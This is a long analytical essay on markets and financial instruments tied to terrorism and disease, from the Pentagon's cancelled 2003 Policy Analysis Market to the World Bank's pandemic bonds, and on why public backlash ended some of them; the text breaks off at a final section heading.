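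The market maker needed a subsidy because it would, on balance, lose money to the traders. The team had budgeted $50,000 for these losses, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. At the press conference in July 2003, Senator Wyden imagined someone buying contracts on a prime minister's assassination at 5 cents each and collecting $1 for each when he died. Even if such a contract had existed, a $30 bet would have bought 600 of them and earned a $570 profit.

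Sources disagree about when trading would have started. Bailey reported that the Pentagon hoped to enrol 10,000 traders by October 2003 at a cost of $8 million. According to Hanson, Foster had asked for $8 million more for the wider research program but never got it. Registration was to open on 1 August, a hundred testers with $100 each were to start trading on 1 September, and the public was to join on 1 January 2004.

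### From the evening news to cancellation

Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, built a website for the market that June. A sample trading screen, faintly visible in the background, showed a few colourful examples: the assassination of Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden and Dorgan based their case on these examples.

On Monday 28 July 2003, the day of the senators' press conference, ABC carried the story on its 6:30 evening news, according to *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate Democrats, called the plan "perhaps the most irresponsible, outrageous and poorly thought-out" he had heard from the administration. By 3 p.m. on Tuesday, less than 21 hours after ABC's broadcast, the business channel CNNfn was reporting that the Pentagon had scrapped the plan, according to *Press Coverage of Robin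 Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*.

CNN reported that the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee announced the decision, while Hanson says the defense secretary announced it that morning. Some later accounts date the closure to August, perhaps because John Poindexter, the official in charge of the program, left the Pentagon that month. Hanson complains that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true, or whether it could drop the offending parts.

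The accusations were partly wrong. The economist Hal Varian wrote in a newspaper column, quoted in *A Good Idea, Killed by Bad P.R*, that "assassination futures were not among the planned securities". Traders could propose their own contracts, and the website had only speculated that some might propose assassinations. The essential contracts were indexes, such as a political instability index that might combine the number of demonstrations, unemployment, arrests and assassination attempts. Varian doubted that many people would have objected if the Pentagon had presented the market this way.

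He may have been too optimistic, because the plan also included contracts on casualties. A trader who correctly forecast that terrorists would kill more Westerners the next quarter would have profited. The senators were therefore right that some traders would gain from terrorist killings, although they were wrong about the particular contracts. In the experiments by Inbar and colleagues, people blamed an investor most when he seemed to want the disaster, and a buyer of casualty contracts would have seemed to want one.

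The senators also had a reason to attack this particular office, and a similar market run by a less controversial agency might have lasted longer than a day. Poindexter had been a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, and his office was developing Total Information Awareness, a surveillance project that alarmed privacy advocates. Earlier that summer, the Senate had voted to cancel the office's funding because of that project, though the House had not. Two months after the betting scandal, Congress shut down the rest of the office's research.

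Private companies were already running similar markets. Bailey found contracts on Tradesports, a betting site, on whether anyone would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by the end of July and whether Osama bin Laden would be captured by the end of September. IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) adds that traders had bet on the fall of Saddam Hussein. No senator held a press conference about these private markets. Wyden had objected to a "federal betting parlor", and the government's involvement may have mattered as much as the betting.

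### Would it have told analysts anything?

*Pricing Political Risks with Prediction Markets* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2004) sets out the economists' case for the market, which is that the chance of profit leads traders to look for new information, and their trades then put it into the price. But terrorists know the most about their own attacks, and Wyden asked why they wouldn't bet, either to raise money or to mislead the Americans.

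Bailey reports that Hanson answered the first worry by saying that terrorists who bet to make money would be giving away their plans, as paid informants do. But with stakes of a few tens of dollars, they would have earned very little for that information.

To answer the worry about deception, Bailey imagines contracts on 50 Middle Eastern leaders, one of whom is assassinated in an average year, so each has a 2% chance of being killed. If terrorists buy enough contracts on President Mubarak of Egypt to push his price to 4%, they draw some attention to him, but not much away from any one of the other 49. They also lose money when he survives. Bailey doesn't consider the opposite trick, in which terrorists sell contracts on their real target. They could hide a genuine warning by pushing that price from 6% back down to 2%. Other traders could profit by buying at 2%, but they would do so only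 if they were confident that the danger was real. The team took manipulation seriously and began laboratory experiments on it at the start of the project.

It is also doubtful that the market would have worked. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, pointed out that the website had only five static pages, and that nobody seemed clear about who could trade, what they could trade or how trades would be settled. In the comments on a post at Econlib (2005), he listed what a real exchange needs, including arrangements for holding traders' money, rules on conduct and a way to settle disputes, and doubted that the team could have set all this up in five months. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and that Net Exchange had delivered other markets as promised. Daniel also noted that Tradesports had stopped offering its contracts on the US terrorism alert level, and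 he expected the Pentagon's contracts to attract even fewer traders.

The market might well have closed by 2005 for lack of trade. It might also have produced useful forecasts of unrest but no information about particular attacks, since outsiders can study demonstrations and unemployment. A few months of trading by a hundred testers, with $10,000 in stakes, would have provided some evidence. Because officials cancelled the market, nobody can say whether it would have given valuable warnings.

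### The press changed its mind

Hanson's later study, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, examined how journalists had judged the market. Independent raters scored the impression given by each of 396 articles on a seven-point scale, and Hanson tested whether six features of an article predicted its score. Articles were more favourable if they mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, appeared later, were longer, reported news instead of opinion, or ran in publications that were more prestigious or came out less often.

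According to the abstract, reproduced in *terrorism futures*, each of these features predicted a substantially better impression. A 2,000-word news article that appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days later and mentioned an insider would be solidly favourable. Econlib and Hanson both conclude that the more journalists knew, the more they liked the idea.

The six features are imperfect measures of knowledge, though. Most people with first-hand knowledge of the market, including Hanson, had helped to build it, so an article that quoted one of them would naturally be more favorable. Lateness is ambiguous too, because critics had no reason to keep writing about a market they had already stopped, while its supporters did. One reader of the Econlib post argued that later articles were more favorable because it takes time to think of a justification for a bad idea.

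The study is better evidence about how press reactions changed over time. If journalists' first reactions were the harshest, an official who had waited three months would have faced milder coverage. But the change of tone didn't revive the market. In November 2003, Net Exchange announced plans for a private version without the contracts on violence that had caused the trouble.

### Terrorism insurance in the United States

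Hemenway (2026) recalls in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001. After the attacks, insurers began to exclude it. Construction projects stopped because lenders would not finance buildings without terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act was meant to restart them. It requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, which customers may decline, and commits the government to sharing the losses.

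The treasury secretary must first certify an attack as an act of terrorism, which requires at least $5 million of insured losses. The government then pays only if the industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything more.

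For example, suppose an insurer with $5 billion of premiums loses $10 billion in an attack. Its deductible is $1 billion. The government pays 80% of the remaining $9 billion, or $7.2 billion, and the insurer pays $2.8 billion in total. Insurers pay no premium for this protection, although the Treasury can recover some or all of its money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders across the industry. The government therefore gives no discount to the owner of a well-protected building. Stetler's proposed federal layer for AI would have the same weakness if it didn't charge by risk.

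Congress has changed the terms several times:

| Law | Program extended to the end of | Insurer's deductible, as a share of premiums | Government's share above the deductible | Industry losses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | 2005 | 7%, rising to 15% | 90% | $5 million |
| December 2005 | 2007 | 17.5%, then 20% | 90%, then 85% | $50 million, then $100 million |
| December 2007 | 2014 | 20% | 85% | $100 million |
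| January 2015 | 2020 | 20% | 85%, falling to 80% | $100 million, rising to $200 million |
| December 2019 | 2027 | 20% | 80% | $200 million |

Under the 2003 terms, the government would have paid about $8.7 billion of the same insurer's $10 billion loss, compared with $7.2 billion now.

Consumer advocates and free-market economists had complained that taxpayers were giving a rich industry free protection, and Congress responded with these changes, which reduced that protection. Shrinking the Pentagon's market would not have answered the complaint against it, because opponents objected to betting on murder at any scale. The dispute that delayed the original insurance bill for months in 2002 was about whether victims could claim punitive damages.

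The program has lapsed once, at the end of 2014, after Senator Tom Coburn blocked a vote to renew it, mainly because of an attached measure on licensing insurance agents. Congress revived it on 12 January 2015. No opponent has come closer to ending the program, and the dispute was not about profiting from terror.

In 2026 the extension met little opposition. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June to extend the program for seven years (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The bill's sponsor brought it up under a motion to suspend the rules, a shortcut the House mostly uses for uncontroversial bills (Congressional Record). The House version would raise the threshold for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The Senate passed its own version without a recorded vote on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize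 Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026).

On 7 December, the House schedule listed a vote for the next day on a bill with the Senate version's title, according to Newsroom America. This suggests House leaders meant to accept the Senate's terms. Unless the two chambers pass the same text, the program will expire on 31 December 2027.

Supporters talk about jobs and construction. An insurance trade association told Hemenway that developers need terrorism coverage to secure financing. The bill's House sponsor called it "one of the must-pass measures of this Congress" (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). Nobody in these debates seems to have felt the need to defend the morality of insuring against terrorism.

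The Treasury has never certified an attack under the terrorism insurance program, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. No one has therefore had to defend a government payment to an insurer, and no newspaper has been able to compare one with what a victim's family received. This makes the program's 24 years weaker evidence of public tolerance than they seem.

### Britain's pool and its bond

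Britain has run a similar scheme that has paid claims. After the Irish Republican Army bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London in April 1992, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) withdrew their cover for terrorism. The government and the industry created Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer, in 1993. Its members pass their terrorism risk to Pool Re and pay premiums into a common fund. If the fund ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for that guarantee.

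Pool Re has paid out more than £600 million after attacks, including the bomb that wrecked the centre of Manchester in 1996, and has never had to call on the Treasury. Its best-known controversy was about paying too little, and the public pressure was for more terrorism insurance. After the London Bridge attack in 2017, police closed Borough Market for days, and traders who lost income often couldn't claim because their premises were undamaged. Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that Pool Re could cover such losses.

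In February 2019, Pool Re also issued a catastrophe bond that covered only terrorism. Investors put up £75 million for three years, earned interest of about 6%, and would have lost money if Pool Re's losses had passed a set level. Pool Re replaced it with a £100 million bond in 2022. With a fund of more than £6 billion, Pool Re could have managed without this money. Part of the purpose was to find out whether investors would take the risk at all.

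An earlier bond came at a more sensitive time, only a few months after the Pentagon abandoned its market. In the autumn of 2003, football's governing body, FIFA, sold about $260 million of bonds to insure against cancellation of the 2006 World Cup. Terrorism was one of the main risks. If an attack had stopped the tournament for good, the investors would have lost most of their money. They were in effect betting that terrorism wouldn't stop the tournament, and the amount was thousands of times larger than the $50,000 that Net Exchange had set aside.

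Neither bond seems to have caused a public outcry. That may be only because few people heard of them apart from the professional investors who bought them.

### Cash for informants

The US State Department's Rewards for Justice program, which Congress set up in 1984, pays for information that prevents attacks or leads to the people behind them. By the department's count, it has paid more than $250 million to more than 125 people. One of the earliest large payments, $2 million, went to a man who led investigators to Ramzi Yousef, the organiser of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

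The largest reward followed the deaths of Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay, whom American soldiers killed on 22 July 2003 after a tip from an informant. At the end of that month, the State Department approved $30 million, or $15 million for each son. That same week, the Pentagon dropped a market because someone might win a few hundred dollars from an assassination. Few Americans complained about the State Department's reward, which was openly paid for information that had led to two deaths.

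Roth's account explains this contrast fairly well if the account is about who welcomes the disaster. The informant wanted something that the US government and most Americans also wanted, and his information helped to bring it about. A trader on the Pentagon's exchange might have wanted a successful attack. The State Department had put an exact price on two men, so a general objection to mixing money with human life doesn't explain the difference.

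A serious objection to rewards is that they produce false accusations. The best evidence comes from other American bounties. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, US forces dropped leaflets promising great wealth to anyone who handed over members of al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006) that Pakistan had handed 369 people to the United States and earned bounties worth millions of dollars. Mark and Joshua Denbeaux (2006), lawyers for two prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, used Pentagon records to calculate that Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan militia, had captured 86% of the prisoners there. The United States later released most of the prisoners without charge, though that doesn't show how many had been handed over for a bounty.

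Those bounties were paid on delivery, so someone could collect $5,000 for handing over an innocent traveller before an interrogator found out. Rewards for Justice pays only after investigators have confirmed that the information was useful and the secretary of state has approved the payment. This removes most of the incentive to lie, but very large rewards can restore it. If a false accusation has a 1% chance of passing the checks, a $25 million reward makes it worth $250,000 on average. A $20 million award for reporting an AI developer would create the same problem, so the checks would have to improve as the awards grew, or liars would have to face a penalty.

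This objection is about accuracy, and better design can fix much of the problem. The objection has led to lawsuits and years of criticism of Guantánamo, but not to any serious campaign to stop the State Department from paying informants.

### Airline shares before 11 September

Anyone who knew about the September 2001 attacks in advance could have profited without a terrorism market. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Shares in United Airlines' parent company closed at about $31 on 10 September and at $17.50 on 17 September, when the exchanges reopened. Suppose a trader had paid $1 for each option to sell at $30. Each option would then have been worth at least $12.50, and a $1 million stake would have made a profit of at least $11.5 million.

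Trading in such options did jump shortly before the attacks, on 6 September for United and 10 September for American Airlines. Newspapers around the world reported the suspicion that al-Qaeda or its associates had profited. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that a single American institution with no conceivable link to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United options on 6 September. As part of the same strategy, the institution bought 115,000 shares in American Airlines on 10 September, which would have made little sense if it had known about the attacks. Much of that day's trading in American's options traced back to a newsletter that had recommended them to its subscribers the day before.

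The 9/11 Commission concluded that nobody with advance knowledge of the attacks had profited through the securities markets. In *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, Allen Poteshman (2006) compared the trading with years of earlier records and found it unusual enough to be consistent with foreknowledge. The Commission's explanation is stronger because it relied on investigators who had identified the buyers, while Poteshman worked from trading volumes.

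This episode weakens the practical case against the Pentagon's exchange. The options market offered potential terrorists far more money and less chance of being noticed, yet there is still no good evidence that any of them used it in 2001. The episode also shows that publicity about profiting from terrorism does not always lead to calls to ban the market involved. Millions of people heard that somebody might have made a fortune from the murder of nearly 3,000 people, and they demanded that the authorities catch the traders. No prominent politician proposed abolishing options on airline shares, which pension funds and other investors use every day for ordinary reasons.

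### Which explanation fits

Of these markets, only the Pentagon's had to face a moral backlash against the market itself:

| Case | Outcome | What critics objected to | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | Withdrawn before launch | Gains from murder and terrorism | Publicity, combined with the kind of transaction |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Never seriously attacked | A subsidy to insurers | Demand |
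| Pool Re | Never seriously attacked | Gaps in its cover | Demand |
| Terrorism catastrophe bonds | Never seriously attacked | Nothing that reached the public | The kind of transaction, or a lack of publicity |
| Rewards for Justice | Never seriously attacked | False accusations | The kind of transaction |
| Airline share options | Never seriously attacked | Suspected traders, but not the options themselves | Demand |

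None of the terrorism cases belongs in the "attacked and kept" row of the scale, so none is an example of a market that survived a backlash.

Tetlock's account, which stresses how a deal is described, explains the outcry less well than it first appears to. Varian blamed the outcry on one careless remark about assassinations on the market's website. But Hanson had already appeared on national television in March 2003, in an item called "Trading war futures". On 20 May, DARPA gave Congress an example as alarming as that remark, describing the research as a way to predict a biological attack on Israel. The outcry began only ten weeks later, when two senators called the press.

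The airline options show that publicity alone doesn't explain the outcome either. Those options had millions of dollars of legitimate business behind them, whereas the Pentagon's exchange had no customers. A few researchers lost their contracts when it was cancelled, while ending terrorism insurance could have stopped building work in Manhattan. Senators could therefore condemn the exchange without hurting their voters. Demand protects a market once people object to it, but it can't explain why nobody objected to the terrorism bonds, which hardly anyone needed. Either people don't mind investors who hope for peace, or they never heard of the bonds. Finding out which is true would require a disaster bond that received front-page coverage.

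## Pandemic bonds, mortality bonds and influenza markets

One disaster bond did become notorious. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money to the world's poorest countries if an epidemic spread. By early 2020 critics were attacking the Bank for paying investors generously while people died. The Bank then dropped a second issue it had been preparing.

The idea came from the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. Donors had been slow to send money, and Jim Yong Kim, a doctor who was then the Bank's president, wanted it ready in advance. Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*, quotes his promise that with the first case of the next outbreak there would be "a bunch of cash that will go right out".

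### What donors bought

The Bank's scheme, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, had two parts. An insurance window held the investors' money and paid out only if an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. A smaller cash window held donors' money, which a committee could spend on outbreaks that didn't meet those conditions.

On 28 June 2017, the World Bank announced the sale of $320 million of three-year bonds (World Bank, 2017). It also arranged $105 million of swaps, which are private contracts that pay out on the same conditions as the bonds. The terms below come from that announcement and the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). The estimated losses come from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in the catastrophe bond directory of Artemis, a trade publication.

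| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Interest above LIBOR, a benchmark rate | 6.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Estimated average loss | 3.57% a year | 7.74% a year |
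| Most that investors could lose to a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

Some accounts, including Alloway's, give interest rates 0.4 percentage points higher for each class. Investors wanted far more of the bonds than the Bank was selling, so it offered less interest than it had first proposed. Pension funds bought 42% of Class B. Japan, Germany and the Bank's own fund for poor countries paid for the cover, and the countries it protected paid nothing.

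Based on the estimated losses, the insurance window would pay out an average of $21.4 million a year (3.57% of $275 million plus 7.74% of $150 million). The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* puts the cost at around $36 million a year, so donors could expect to get back about 60 cents for each dollar. The AI catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose would return 14 to 20 cents.

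### Ebola deaths that didn't count

An outbreak had to meet all the conditions at the same time. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, counts seven of them. Four largely explain what happened in the two outbreaks that tested the bonds:

| Condition | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2018–2020 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 deaths | Met by December 2018 | Met by February 2020 |
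| 12 weeks since the outbreak began | Met by the end of 2018 | Met on 24 March 2020 |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | Never met | Met by early March 2020 |
| New cases still growing | Irrelevant without the deaths in a second country | Met on 31 March 2020, after one failed test |

The Ebola outbreak began in August 2018 in the east of the country, where fighting made it hard to treat patients. By December it had killed 296 people, according to Artemis' *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger*. If the disease had also spread across a border as the terms required, investors would have lost 30% of Class B, or $28.5 million on the bonds and $16.5 million on the swaps. Artemis reported 1,396 confirmed deaths by June 2019, enough to raise the potential loss to 60%, or $90 million in all.

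That month a family carrying the virus crossed into Uganda to look for treatment, and four people died there (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025, *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*). Uganda had been preparing since the previous August and quickly sent out its response teams (Resolve to Save Lives, *Epidemics That Didn't Happen*). The bonds paid nothing for the outbreak, which had killed 2,299 people by the time it ended in June 2020.

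Under these terms, Uganda's success therefore kept the money from being paid out. Sixteen more deaths in Uganda, with cases still rising, could have released up to $90 million. The facility also could not have helped Uganda prepare, because its rules excluded preparedness and any neighbouring country the disease had not yet reached. Alloway reports that investors asked before the sale whether bodies carried across a border would count.

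Madhav and colleagues partly defend the trigger, arguing that the Bank had bought cover for epidemics that spread across several countries, so critics should have questioned that choice instead of the formula. But Kim had promised that money would come with the first case, and few people outside the bond market would have known that deaths in one country were not enough to trigger a payout. The cash window did provide $50 million for this outbreak, after $11.4 million for a smaller one earlier in 2018.

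### Waiting for COVID-19 to grow

Under the bonds' terms, COVID-19 began on 31 December 2019, when China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a new illness, and nothing could be paid for the next 12 weeks. By 2 March, some traders were offering only 5 cents on the dollar for Class B bonds, down from about 50 cents a week earlier. They evidently thought a payout was almost certain, six weeks before it was official.

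The delay after the 12 weeks came from the growth condition. AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm, had to compare new cases over two weeks in the countries that borrow from the Bank. On 9 April, AIR reported that its first calculation showed no growth. Artemis suggests that falling numbers in China had hidden the increase elsewhere. On 16 April, when the virus had killed almost 150,000 people, AIR reported that its second calculation showed cases had been growing since 31 March.

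The payout was the maximum for a coronavirus:

- Class A: 16.67% of $225 million in bonds and $50 million in swaps, or about $45.8 million
- Class B: all of the $95 million in bonds and $55 million in swaps, or $150 million

These totaled $195.84 million. On 27 April the committee divided the money among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million, and all of it had arrived by the end of September. Even the largest grant would have been about 7 cents a person in a country with Nigeria's population.

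The Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the last condition. For those countries, the money arrived early in the pandemic. Meenan replies that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe crisis were clear much sooner. He also argues that the growth test was fragile, because the bonds might easily have paid nothing if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

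### Who made money

| Group | Paid or lost | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | $107.2 million in premiums | Nothing for themselves |
| Bond investors | $132.5 million of their capital | About $96 million in interest |
| Parties to the swaps | $63.3 million | Part of the premiums |
| Poor countries | Nothing | $195.8 million from the insurance window and $61.4 million from the cash window |

Bond investors as a group thus lost about $36 million, even before allowing for the ordinary interest they could have earned elsewhere. Class A investors came out slightly ahead, earning about $44 million above LIBOR over three years and losing $37.5 million of their capital. Class B investors earned about $32 million above LIBOR and lost all $95 million of their capital.

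The poorest countries received $1.83 for every dollar of premium. That doesn't make the bonds a good purchase, any more than a winning ticket makes a lottery a good investment, as the Center for Global Development argues. Still, the common complaint that investors got rich at the expense of the sick was wrong about the final result, though it was true when most critics made it. At the end of February 2020, investors had collected almost $100 million, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020), and the insurance window had paid nothing to anyone who was ill.

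### The case against the bonds, and the replies

The most persistent critic was Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the Bank for more than thirty years, much of that time on pandemics. She argued in a *Nature* article, quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, that the Bank had attracted investors by making a payout unlikely. She told a British newspaper that the design "waits for people to die". Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020) cites research by Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics, who found that only two of 60 past outbreaks would have triggered a payout.

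Jonas's account of the trigger is incomplete, because a rare payout also benefits whoever pays the premium. If investors expect to lose 4% a year instead of 8%, they will accept less interest. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, since it made their risk harder to judge and gave them an excuse to charge more. The donors' limited budget may have shaped the strict terms as much as the investors' wishes did.

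Lawrence Summers, the former World Bank chief economist whose name was on the 1991 memo about moving pollution to poor countries, attacked the whole purchase. In April 2019 he called the facility "an embarrassing mistake" and a symptom of "financial goofiness", according to Devex's *What should David Malpass prioritize?* In a February 2020 email, he compared it to insuring his toaster. People insure against losses they can't afford, and the World Bank could easily afford this one. The Center for Global Development found that the Bank's payments to countries had changed by more than $430 million in eight of the previous nine years, so a sudden bill of that size would not have been unusual.

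Delay was the more serious fault if the money was meant to stop an epidemic. In 2014 the WHO estimated that an effective response to Ebola would cost $5 million in the first month. Three months later the figure was $71 million, and a month after that, $490 million. Money that arrives after 14 weeks may therefore buy only a small fraction of what it would have at the start.

Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* reports that Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's adviser on pandemic finance, replied that the facility filled the gap between the first cases and large-scale international relief. Swiss Re, one of the two reinsurers that helped design the bonds, says the insurance was meant to get money to poor countries quickly, not to curb the spread of disease. These aims are reasonable for a policy that pays after 14 weeks, but they fall far short of Kim's promise.

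Morton Lane, a specialist in catastrophe bonds, made the best argument for the purchase. Bond markets had almost shut in March 2020, and he pointed out that the Bank might not be able to borrow in a severe enough crisis. Money it had already secured would then be worth having at almost any price. Artemis' *World Bank shelves plan for PEF 2.0 & further pandemic cat bonds* endorses this argument. The Bank ended up planning to spend $160 billion over 15 months, more than 800 times what the bonds and swaps provided. Lane's scenario could still happen, but a few hundred million dollars would fill little of a gap that size.

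### Why there was no second issue

In early 2019 the Bank said it was improving the structure and would market a new version around May 2020. In July 2020 a spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0", according to KFF's summary of the report. The Bank declined to comment when Alloway asked about the bonds. Artemis understood that work on better triggers had stopped while the press was attacking the first issue for paying out slowly and for overpaying investors. The criticism therefore probably mattered, but it included at least two complaints, and only the one about overpaying investors concerns profiting from disease.

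Most of the prominent critics would not have objected to private profit from a scheme that worked. The Center for Global Development urged the Bank to drop the bonds and give the savings to schemes such as the Caribbean's catastrophe insurance fund, which announced a payment within hours of Haiti's 2010 earthquake. That fund also pays private reinsurers to carry part of its risk. Jonas and Summers would probably have opposed even a well-designed bond, on the grounds that governments can borrow more cheaply. Neither argument is a sign of repugnance in Roth's sense.

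Susan Erikson, a health researcher at Simon Fraser University, came closer to a moral objection. In *Global health futures?* (Erikson 2019), she asks whether investors should be able to make money speculating on pandemics. But even she didn't demand a ban, and on what to do about a profit motive in relieving suffering, she wrote, "Maybe nothing, maybe something." Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The devil's in the detail*, list private profiteering among the faults of schemes like this one, alongside poor design and a lack of transparency. The bonds also attracted some cruder hostility, and Euromoney's *Coronavirus* complained that the Bank had failed to refute "lunatic conspiracy theories" about them.

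The Bank's later conduct is better evidence of why it stopped selling pandemic bonds than its critics' words are. It went on arranging catastrophe bonds for storms and earthquakes, which also pay investors well for risks that fall on poor people. Jamaica's bond drew similar complaints in 2024, when Hurricane Beryl damaged the country but the air pressure didn't fall low enough to trigger a payout. Jamaica kept the bond, and it paid the full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. If the Bank had stopped selling pandemic bonds because it feared anger at investors' profits, it would have had the same reason to stop selling storm and earthquake bonds.

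A second issue of pandemic bonds would also have been harder to sell. Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors because a disaster such as an earthquake in Mexico rarely hurts their other holdings. COVID-19 caused losses on the pandemic bonds and on shares at the same time, so investors would have wanted a higher interest rate. Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm had bought some of the first bonds, told Alloway that it would probably have bought new ones if they excluded COVID-19. But the Bank could hardly have asked donors in the summer of 2020 to pay for pandemic insurance that didn't cover COVID-19.

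The bonds most likely ended because the cover was slow and expensive, but the interest payments to investors turned a technical failure into a scandal. Critics objected that investors were being paid on time while the sick were not. This anger differed from the kind Inbar and colleagues measured, since nobody could think the bondholders were hoping for an epidemic. A faster trigger would have addressed most of the critics' complaint, though it would also have raised the premium.

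### Bonds on the death rate

Swiss Re had already sold a bond whose payout depended on many people dying, and hardly anyone complained. Reinsurers owe life insurers money when policyholders die, so a severe pandemic could ruin a reinsurer. In December 2003, about five months after the Pentagon abandoned its terrorism market, Swiss Re raised $400 million through a company called Vita Capital to cover this risk. The payout was tied to an index of death rates in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Switzerland.

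Investors would lose nothing unless the index rose above 130% of its 2002 level, and they would lose everything at 150%. Between those points the loss rose in a straight line:

share lost = (index − 130) ÷ 20

At 140%, for example, they would lose half their money and Swiss Re would keep $200 million. In return for taking this risk, investors earned 1.35 percentage points above LIBOR. Swiss Re repeated the arrangement five times between 2005 and 2015.

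Swiss Re collects when people die, but only to offset the life insurance claims it then owes. Participants in Inbar's experiments placed little blame on an investor who profited from deaths only to offset a loss in this way.

The mortality bonds also help to explain the anger at the World Bank. The age-adjusted American death rate rose by about 17% in 2020. On the 2003 terms, investors would have lost nothing from a rise of that size and would have kept collecting interest through the worst pandemic in a century. Critics found the same thing offensive about the World Bank's investors in 2019. But when a mortality bond doesn't pay out, a large reinsurer bears the loss, not a clinic in the Congo. This suggests that the anger was mostly about the victims who went without, although the mortality bonds' obscurity must also have shielded them from criticism.

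### Nurses betting on flu

The closest medical counterpart to the Pentagon's exchange opened little more than a year after the exchange collapsed. Philip Polgreen, a doctor at the University of Iowa, and the economists Forrest Nelson and George Neumann set up a market in the 2004–05 flu season. Nurses, doctors and other health workers traded contracts on how widespread flu would be in Iowa in a given week, as measured by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The researchers gave them grant money to trade with, so the traders risked none of their own.

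A school nurse who noticed many absences could buy contracts predicting a week of high flu activity long before the absences appeared in official figures. Polgreen, Nelson and Neumann reported in 2007 that prices predicted flu activity in the state two to four weeks ahead. This was a short pilot in one state, but it produced more evidence than the Pentagon's exchange had a chance to. The researchers later ran markets on bird flu and swine flu.

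Anyone who held contracts on a severe week of flu gained if more people fell ill, and flu kills thousands of Americans in an ordinary year. If people objected to every bet on death, whatever the stakes or benefits, we would expect someone to have tried to close this market, but no senator seems to have done so. Its design may have made it less offensive. The researchers chose traders who treated the disease for a living, nobody could get rich from a small research grant, and the contracts were about "flu activity" rather than deaths. Or the market may have escaped notice because it had so few traders. It eventually closed, and there is no sign that public anger was the reason.

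### Insuring businesses against a shutdown

In spring 2020 many American businesses discovered that their insurance didn't cover closures caused by a virus. That May, Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modeled on terrorism insurance. Once the industry's losses passed $250 million, the government would pay 95% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. Alloway gives the limit as $750 billion a year.

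Insurers had welcomed the terrorism program but opposed this one, because a pandemic can close businesses everywhere at once. An insurers' trade association estimated that closures were costing small firms at least $255 billion a month. All US property and casualty insurers together had about $800 billion of capital, enough to cover about three months of those losses. The association proposed that the government pay businesses directly.

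Clarke and Meusz also describe a form of moral hazard in *The future of pandemic financing*. If insurers paid for the cost of a shutdown, a government could extend it at their expense. Demand was a problem too. Clarke and Meusz write that insurers in rich countries had offered businesses pandemic policies before 2020, but "no-one bought them". Lenders had insisted on terrorism insurance but did not require pandemic insurance.

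The bill never reached a vote in either chamber. The public was angry with insurers that year mainly because they refused claims, as traders at London's Borough Market had been. No influential person seems to have argued that insuring against a pandemic was wrong.

### Outbreak money and measles bets since 2020

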